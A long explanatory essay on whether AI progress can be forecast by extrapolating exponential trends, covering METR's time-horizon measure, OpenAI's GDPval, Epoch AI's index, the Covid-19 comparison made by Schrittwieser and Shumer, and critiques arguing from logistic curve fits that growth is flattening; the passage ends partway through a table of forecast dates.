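# Whether AI progress can be forecast by extending an exponential trend, and the comparison with Covid-19

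## How AI progress is measured and what makes a trend exponential

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a curve fitted to past measurements. Several measures of AI capability have grown roughly exponentially for years, and some researchers argue that continuing the curve is the best forecast available for the next few months to few years. They often compare AI to Covid-19 in early 2020, when case numbers were small but doubled every few days, and many people who looked only at the small numbers dismissed the epidemic. Some critics think the AI curve is already flattening, or that the measurements are too poor to support a forecast. Others expect a collapse in investment to break the trend. Other people find the exponential forecast too cautious because they think growth is speeding up. All of these positions concern a small number of charts.

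### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If the quantity starts at q₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it has reached

q(t) = q₀ × 2^(t/d)

A quantity that doubles every 196 days goes through 365/196 ≈ 1.86 doublings in a year, so it grows about 3.6-fold. With a doubling time of 123 days, it grows about 7.8-fold. Over three years, the slower rate produces about 48-fold growth and the faster rate about 480-fold. Forecasts of AI capability that assume doubling every six months or every four therefore differ by about a factor of ten after three years.

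On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. The point where it seems to take off has no special significance, because it depends on how far the axis runs. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the axis represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ q = log₂ q₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d, so the usual test for exponential growth is whether the points on a logarithmic chart form a straight line. Growth is faster than exponential if the points bend upward, which means the doubling time is shrinking, and slower if they bend downward. A downward bend eventually appears on a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling.

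The best-known precedent for forecasting this way comes from computer chips. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts that Intel's cofounder Gordon Moore saw the density of components on a chip doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. "Moore's law" held for more than 50 years, although Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975.

### Why most test scores cannot show exponential growth

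Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and report the percentage that a system gets right. Because a percentage can't exceed 100, a system that scores 30% can double its score only once, however fast its abilities grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, also points out that a wide range of ability produces almost the same score near 0% or 100%.

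Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems nearly always pass and the test no longer measures improvement. Someone then writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a chart full of separate rising lines that no one can join into a long trend. No one in 2025 could forecast the benchmark scores of 2027 models either, because the tests hard enough to challenge those models did not yet exist.

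### METR's time horizon

In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed a way around this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) replaced the percentage with a length of time, called the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it can keep doubling, and it puts a trivial question and a day-long programming project on the same scale.

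The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

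The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. Each AI system ran in software that let it use a computer and attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

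Human time turned out to predict AI success well. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the study, the best models of early 2025 succeeded almost always on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. For each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve through this decline:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

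Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, and since σ(0) = 1/2, the predicted chance of success is 50%. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

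For a model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes and, for illustration, β = 0.86 with natural logarithms, the curve predicts an 89% chance of success on a 10-minute task, 80% on a 22-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and 22% on an eight-hour task. The 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

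The formula also implies that benchmark scores flatten even while horizons keep growing. Suppose a test contains only one-hour tasks and the horizon doubles steadily. With the same β, the score takes a little over seven doublings to rise from 10% to 90%, then slowly approaches 100% while the horizon keeps doubling. A flat score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that ability has stopped improving.

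### The seven-month doubling

Finally, METR plotted each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR repeated the analysis with 228 tasks and newer models and found a doubling time of 196 days. METR rounds both figures to seven months.

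The table shows the arithmetic behind the line. The horizons of GPT-2 and o3 come from the 2025 study. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the others, which are rounded readings of METR's later chart. All the models are OpenAI's except Claude Opus 4.6, which is Anthropic's.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-2 | Months since GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
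| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 6.9 | 49 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 10.2 | 70 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | 11.7 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 12.4 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 14.4 | 84 |

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the horizon doubled about once every seven months. Later models have exceeded that pace, which some forecasters interpret as acceleration, but the newest estimates are also the least certain. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours.

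Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the line than in the position of any one point. If their tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the line without changing its slope. A tenfold error of this kind would shift a forecast by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at seven months each. An error in the doubling time would affect the forecast much more, and the doubling time can depend on the choice of tasks. When the researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, growth was again exponential but the doubling time was only about 70 days. They suspect that part of the difference comes from how annotators estimated the time humans would need for each task.

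Kwa and colleagues extended the main trend line and forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers noise in the data, but not the chance that the trend itself changes or that results on these tasks do not carry over to real work. The researchers say most of their uncertainty comes from those two possibilities.

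METR explains why it fits an exponential on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements. It reports that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because a logistic curve fitted only to its early part gives very different ceilings after tiny changes in the data. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these points, but it does not show that there is no ceiling.

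### Training compute and composite scores

Forecasters also extend trends in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in AI training had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. That historical rate is weak evidence of the present one. Compute has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation. But it measures what developers put into a model, so a forecast of capability also needs an assumption about how much each further doubling improves ability.

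Composite scores combine many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. If the same models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one, their results show how much harder the newer one is. A chain of such comparisons can link models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve relating a model's index value to its expected score, and models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher values. The index has no maximum and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

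The same progress can be linear on this index and exponential in METR's time horizon, which is measured in minutes. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). A steady 14 points a year is linear growth. But when Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a doubling time of about 130 days.

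The claim that AI is improving exponentially is incomplete unless it names the quantity that is growing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that exponential claims about capability itself also require a measure whose units always represent the same amount of improvement, and that no available measure has such units. The time horizon has this problem too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecast on an uneven scale can still be useful, as long as it predicts the measured quantity rather than intelligence in general.

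### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI system can work alone. METR explains that when AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages. A series of short tasks does not count as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. An example of what METR means by a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault.

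The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate varies widely between them. GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied similar methods outside software development, in fields such as self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, and reported similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

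The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer, and the people timed on them were new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell short of those based on the maintainers' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

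OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's chart, a public model had already passed 50% success on tasks of around 12 hours the previous February. The two estimates use different tasks and different ways of judging success, so they are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's own success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

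## The argument that the trend will continue and most people are missing it

Julian Schrittwieser argued for extrapolating the trend in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He had worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. By 2025 he was a researcher at Anthropic, according to Longport's *AI Expert*, so he knew the field from inside and had a commercial stake in it. But his evidence came from outside Anthropic. He used METR's chart and a test by OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

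### Two mistakes about AI progress

Schrittwieser begins with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Anyone who extended the exponential trends, he writes, could see roughly when the pandemic would arrive and how large it would be, yet politicians, journalists and most commentators still treated it as "a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon". Extending the trend took only multiplication, as in an example from the mathematician Helmut Harbrecht in Uni Nova's *Even mathematicians sometimes get it wrong*. He assumes that each infected person infects 3.5 others within four days. One case then leads to almost 43 new infections after 12 days and, if nothing slows the spread, about 275,000 after 40 days.

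Schrittwieser thinks that talk of an AI plateau or bubble repeats this failure. Some people see AI make mistakes when it writes programs or designs websites, and they conclude that it will never do such work as well as a person, or will never matter much. Yet these abilities were science fiction a few years earlier. Others try two consecutive models, notice little difference in conversation and conclude that progress has stopped.

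Steady exponential growth can easily give that impression. If a company releases a model every three months and the time horizon doubles every seven months, each model's horizon is about 35% longer than the last one's. Few people would notice the difference in conversation, especially if the older model already answered their questions well. After two years, however, the horizon is almost 11 times as long.

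When Schrittwieser wrote, the best model in METR's original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was seven months old, which is one doubling time. He could therefore compare METR's trend line with models released after METR drew it, and he finds Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 slightly above it. METR put their horizons at about 109, 114 and 137 minutes. At that rate of doubling, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes would have grown to about 95 minutes by early August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also suggested that recent progress may have been faster than the long-term trend.

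The new models are better evidence that growth continued than that it sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the confidence intervals of the original estimates as 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Both intervals include 95 minutes, the time horizon expected from the old trend.

### GDPval and the rest of the economy

Schrittwieser expects readers to object that software tasks reveal little about other work, since they are the tasks that engineers at AI companies know best. He answers with GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in the same month. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and selects the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers, and together earn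 $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, spreadsheet or set of slides. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

OpenAI's published comparison covers only 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Professionals from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled products, some by AI and some by a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Quality was also partly a matter of taste, and two human graders agreed 71% of the time.

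Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders judged 47.6% of its products to be at least as good as the human expert's. Among OpenAI's own models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 35.2% for o3 in April 2025 and 39.0% for GPT-5 that August.

Schrittwieser sees a trend here similar to METR's. But Patwardhan and colleagues write that performance increased "roughly linearly", and OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) also calls the trend linear. A straight line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would put o3 at about 32%, and an exponential curve would put it at about 29%. o3 scored 35.2%, which is above both but closer to the straight line.

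The same numbers look more favourable when expressed as odds, which have no ceiling, unlike win rates. GPT-4o won one comparison for every seven it lost, and GPT-5 won about one for every 1.6 it lost. The odds therefore doubled about every seven months, the same as METR's doubling time. That match is probably a coincidence, because it depends on two endpoints, and most of the gain came before o3. Schrittwieser concedes that the plot may seem to level off at GPT-5. He attributes this to OpenAI having designed GPT-5 mainly for consumers, and points out that Claude Opus 4.1 did much better at almost the same date.

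GDPval is stronger evidence that AI progress reaches many occupations than that it is exponential. Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, a pattern also seen in METR's tasks. GDPval's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they exclude work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

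### Three dated predictions

Schrittwieser argues that it would be extremely surprising if improvements that had lasted for years, across many industries, suddenly stopped. From what he calls a relatively conservative extrapolation, he predicts that:

1. by mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for a full day of eight working hours;
2. before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries;
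3. by the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

Only the eight-hour prediction follows directly from a doubling time. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 137 minutes. Reaching eight hours, or 480 minutes, requires log₂(480/137) ≈ 1.81 doublings, which would take 12.7 months if each doubling takes seven months and 7.2 months if each takes four. METR later revised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, using more tasks, which reduces the number of doublings needed to 1.17.

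| GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 | Eight hours if doubling takes seven months | Eight hours if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 137 minutes (original estimate) | Late August 2026 | Mid-March 2026 |
| 214 minutes (revised estimate) | Mid-April 2026 | Late December 2025 |

Given the figures available to Schrittwieser, reaching eight hours by mid-2026 required a doubling time of about six months, slightly faster than METR's long-term trend. His prediction was therefore a little less conservative than he suggests, though METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed eight hours by February 2026.

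The dates also depend on treating a 50% success rate as good enough. Few employers would say that a worker who fails half their tasks can work alone for a day. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, GPT-5's was about 27 minutes, which is 4.1 doublings short of eight hours. AI would then reach eight hours in January 2028 with a seven-month doubling time, or in December 2026 with a four-month one. At the slower pace, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast by more than a year.

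The prediction about matching experts hardly depends on exponential growth if GDPval is the measure. Graders found Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time, 2.4 percentage points short of half, and OpenAI's models had been gaining about 1.8 points a month. But matching experts on short, fully explained assignments is much easier than matching them in their jobs, and Schrittwieser does not say which he means. His prediction for 2027 is even vaguer, since he sets no threshold for "frequently" or "many".

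### Shumer's essay and the upheaval in ordinary lives

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing assistant company OthersideAI, took the Covid comparison to a far larger audience. Shumer (2026) wrote *Something Big Is Happening* for people outside the technology industry, starting with his parents. The essay had 73 million views within about two days by X's own unreliable count, according to the interview *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). *Fortune* published a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026).

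Shumer asks readers to remember February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and how the entire world then changed in about three weeks. He believes society is at the same stage with something "much, much bigger than Covid". While Schrittwieser mainly forecast what models would be able to do, Shumer forecasts what will happen to people with ordinary office jobs. He expects AI to overtake workers in law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service at their own work, probably within one to five years. He advises them to save money, be careful about new debt and spend an hour a day experimenting with AI.

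His main evidence is his experience at his own job. He describes an app to the AI in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to finished software that the AI has already tested. In the interview he says that programming is about a year ahead of other fields because AI companies have concentrated on it. If he is right, people in other fields will soon experience what programmers are experiencing now. GDPval gives this some support, since models improved on work from many occupations, but it doesn't establish a one-year lag.

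Shumer also uses METR's trend. Starting from a horizon of nearly five hours in late 2025, he expects AI to work independently for days within a year, for weeks within two and for months within three. A seven-month doubling time gives similar horizons of 16 hours after one year, 52 hours after two and 170 hours (just over a month of working time) after three. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would pass a month before the end of the second year. Kwa and colleagues had found that month-long tasks could come as soon as early 2027 if the faster growth of 2024–2025 continued.

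Even if Shumer is right about capability, there will be no upheaval until employers put the technology to use. He accepts that this will take some time, so his forecast of one to five years is much longer than the three weeks in his comparison with Covid-19. Sceptics quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Something big is happening on Ai, like Covid'* think the comparison overestimates how fast companies can change.

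Shumer later made a more modest claim. As Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI* reports, he said that people deserve a warning even if there is only a small chance that events unfold as he expects. This argument for precaution could be right even if his forecast is probably wrong. It is a better reason to make small preparations, such as learning to use AI tools, than to give up a career.

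### The shared argument, premise by premise

Schrittwieser and Shumer do not set out their reasoning formally, but the argument they share needs roughly these premises:

1. Important measures of AI capability have grown exponentially for years. (About AI)
2. Such a trend will probably continue for the next few months to few years, because nothing now visible is about to stop it. (About AI)
3. The measures reflect abilities that matter in real work, so more growth on them means large practical effects. (About AI)
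4. People tend to judge a fast-growing quantity by its present size and underestimate where it will soon be. (About human judgement)
5. In early 2020 most commentators made this mistake about Covid-19, and those who extended the curve were right. (About human judgement)
6. Most people who doubt rapid AI progress are making the same mistake now. (About human judgement)

Shumer needs another premise, that new capabilities will quickly disrupt ordinary jobs. This one is about employers and institutions as much as about AI.

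The forecast depends only on premises 1 to 3. If Covid-19 had never happened, METR's chart would look the same and support the same prediction. The premises about human judgement explain why so many people could be wrong, and so why their doubts should count for little, but they can't show that the doubters are wrong. Someone can accept that people misjudge exponential growth and still have a good reason to think a particular curve will bend. So premise 6 can't be established before premises 1 and 2.

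People may also fail to learn from earlier such mistakes, which would explain the "again" in Schrittwieser's title. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, suggests that people who avoid imagining the effects of exponential growth may later avoid remembering that failure. He recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens.

Shumer also offers a simpler explanation, that many people are judging old technology. He says free versions of AI products are more than a year behind the paid ones. At a seven-month doubling time, a year-old model has less than a third of the time horizon of a current one. He thinks people who tried AI in 2023 and found it unimpressive were right at the time.

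GDPval shows how such a judgement could be correct and then quickly go out of date. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a task, checks the result and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that checking takes 109 minutes on average and doing the task takes 404. Ignoring the model's own running time, the professional saves time on average only if the model succeeds on more than 27% of tasks (109/404). GPT-4o, which succeeded on 12.5%, would have slowed the work down. GPT-5, at 39.0%, would have cut the average time by about 12%. A steady rise in quality can therefore turn a tool that wastes time into one that saves it within little more than a year, and people who gave up on the earlier model have no particular reason to notice.

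### Why straight lines often last

Premise 2 draws on a general argument about technological trends. A single method usually follows an S-shaped curve, improving quickly and then leveling off as it reaches its limits. But if an industry keeps moving to new methods before the old ones level off, total progress can stay close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Critics may therefore be right about the limit of the current method and still be wrong about the trend, because they can't foresee what will replace it.

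Moore's law is the standard example of an exponential trend that no single invention could have sustained. Engineers kept it going for more than 50 years by repeatedly changing the light they used to print circuits, the materials and eventually the shape of the transistor.

In a more recent example from AI, many commentators argued in late 2024 that progress was slowing because training ever-larger models on more text was bringing smaller gains. Around the same time, developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures sped up around then. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics.

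The argument is strongest when growth has many independent sources. Suppose ten advances contribute equally to a seven-month doubling time. If one runs out and nothing replaces it, the doubling time lengthens only to 7.8 months. If one advance instead provides half the growth and runs out, the doubling time becomes 14 months. If all the advances depend on the same input, such as rapidly growing spending on computing, they could all slow down together.

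A trend's age also gives a rough idea of how long it is likely to last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for when nothing else is known: if the present is a random moment in the life of something that has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). METR's trend was about 6.6 years old when Schrittwieser wrote, so the rule gives it a 90% chance of lasting until mid-2026 and a 75% chance of lasting until the end of 2027. A sudden stop within months would indeed have been surprising, but a stop within the following few years would have been much less so.

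## The argument that the curve is already flattening

A forecast that extends an exponential trend can fail even if growth slows only gradually. A curve that will eventually level off looks almost exactly like an exponential one until late in its rise. Some critics think AI progress is following such a curve and has already passed its steepest point.

### The logistic curve

The standard model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve. It assumes that growth slows as a quantity uses up the room it has left. In an epidemic, for example, infected people meet fewer and fewer people who can still catch the disease. If y is the current value, K the ceiling and k the growth rate at the start, the growth rate at any moment is

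k(1 − y/K)

While y is a small fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y approaches K, growth approaches zero. Now let E be the value that the quantity would have reached by the same date if it had never slowed. Solving the equation gives

y = E / (1 + E/K)

The curve stops getting steeper at its inflection point, where E equals K and y is half of K. The table shows how little sign there is of this point earlier in the curve.

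| Exponential path (E) as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall of the logistic curve | Doublings of E left before the inflection point | Doubling time, if it began at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 9% | 3.3 | 7.7 months |
| 25% | 20% | 2 | 8.8 months |
| 50% | 33% | 1 | 10.5 months |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 14 months |

When the exponential path reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 9% below it. But the inflection point is then just 3.3 doublings away, or a little under two years if each doubling takes seven months.

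A 9% gap is far too small to detect on METR's chart. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 is 214 minutes, so a 9% gap would be about 20 minutes, but the confidence interval runs from 45% below the estimate to 124% above it. The intervals exaggerate the uncertainty when comparing models, because they allow for an entirely different set of tasks, whereas METR gives most models the same ones. But estimates can move by more than 9% even when the tasks stay the same. When METR switched to new testing software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

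The claim that AI has passed the inflection point is bold, because under the formula the curve is then at half its ceiling and can never double again.

### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), John D. Cook took 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added small random errors and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no answer when the points came from well before the inflection point. It also failed when they ran right up to the inflection point, and adding more points did not help. When the data extended to where the curve reaches 88% of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. Cook's errors were the same size at every point, so they obscured the small early values more than METR's roughly proportional errors would.

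Better measurements would not necessarily solve the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain plenty of information about how fast something grows but very little about what will slow it. The paper gives the example of a process that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Before that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements would not reveal whether the ceiling was low or high. In the paper's simulation of two epidemics with different immunity levels and incubation periods, the case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged widely.

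Logistic curves fitted to early data also tend to level off too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted inflection point usually falls close to the date of the forecast, and the fitted ceiling close to twice the current value. Someone who keeps fitting logistic curves to an exponential trend will therefore keep finding that it is about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 study that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections. By the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

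### A fitted inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the most detailed statistical case for flattening. METR's original study had reported that a logistic curve would put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to newer METR data, the time horizons of 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their paper.

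That inflection date implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, because a logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. METR's estimates on either side of the date were 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July.

The logistic curve fit the 15 horizons closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That is a typical error of about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and about 18 minutes for the exponential (the square roots of those figures).

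Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for the flattening. In their second model, the time horizon is a product:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The "base" curve covers gains from larger models, more data and ordinary training. The "reasoning" curve adds the gains from reasoning training and applies only to models that have had it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each curve contributes. The curves are multiplied together because reasoning training improves a strong model a lot but a weak one only a little. Both curves are logistic, and the fit puts their inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress continued to look exponential because gains from reasoning training accelerated just as gains from the older methods were slowing.

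The paper proves a theorem about a simpler model, in which progress is the product of several components that follow identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, it continues to grow, but more slowly each time another component levels off. After the last, it has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most two doublings remain. The theorem assumes a fixed number of components, so it doesn't show whether researchers will find another.

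Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. They think growth will level off unless someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a much firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract makes almost the same argument and repeats that the goal is not a rigorous forecast. The main addition is a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

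### What the fit depends on

The June 2025 date depends heavily on measuring errors in minutes. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% error counts the same for every model. In minutes, a 20% error is about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, and about one minute for GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes. Because the fit squares the errors, the first counts about a thousand times as much as the second. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and the first four years of data have little effect on it.

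The result fits the early models very badly. A logistic curve with a ceiling near 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025, steep enough to reach 173 minutes by November, gives GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds. That is too low by a factor of dozens at least, but it counts as an error of only five minutes.

Fitting the logarithm of the time horizon suits METR's data better than fitting minutes, because the measurement errors grow with the horizon, often reaching a factor of two in either direction. Logarithms stop the noisiest estimates from dominating the fit. Fitting minutes can still be reasonable for someone who cares about errors in hours.

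On a logarithmic scale, the only evidence of slowing is the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The horizon doubled in about 126 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, then grew at a rate that would double it in 319 days. But METR's intervals for GPT-5 (68 to 281 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (81 to 411 minutes) overlap over most of their range.

The comparison of 27 with 340 is also weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues scored each curve on the same 15 points used to fit it, measuring errors in minutes. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so one fitted to minimise those errors can never score noticeably worse than an exponential. METR's line was at a further disadvantage because it was fitted to minimise errors in logarithms. The product model has more parameters than the simple logistic curve but scored far worse, at 204. Ge and colleagues had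 fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. They acknowledge that these comparisons are not fair.

A better test is to fit each curve to the earlier data and see which best predicts the later data. Epoch AI ran such a test on eight kinds of curve and found that progress on three of four measures, including METR's, sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the test compared only steady growth with faster growth and could not rule out a later plateau.

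The choice of models also affected the fit. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported it as the highest yet, at 4 hours 49 minutes. That is 289 minutes, well above the fit's implied ceiling of 200. The 15 models match METR's chart from before that date, so Ge and colleagues probably used an earlier copy of the data. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the ceiling. But the fit gives the longest horizons by far the most weight, so including it would have raised the ceiling considerably.

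### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) examines whether the data can settle the shape of the curve. Moss treats the tasks like exam questions. Each AI gets an ability score, and each task gets a difficulty that depends partly on its length and partly on chance, since tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Moss then tries four curves for ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic curve bends upwards, a power law can bend either way, and an S-curve has a ceiling.

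All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The table shows when each predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% success.

| Ability over time | Average forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
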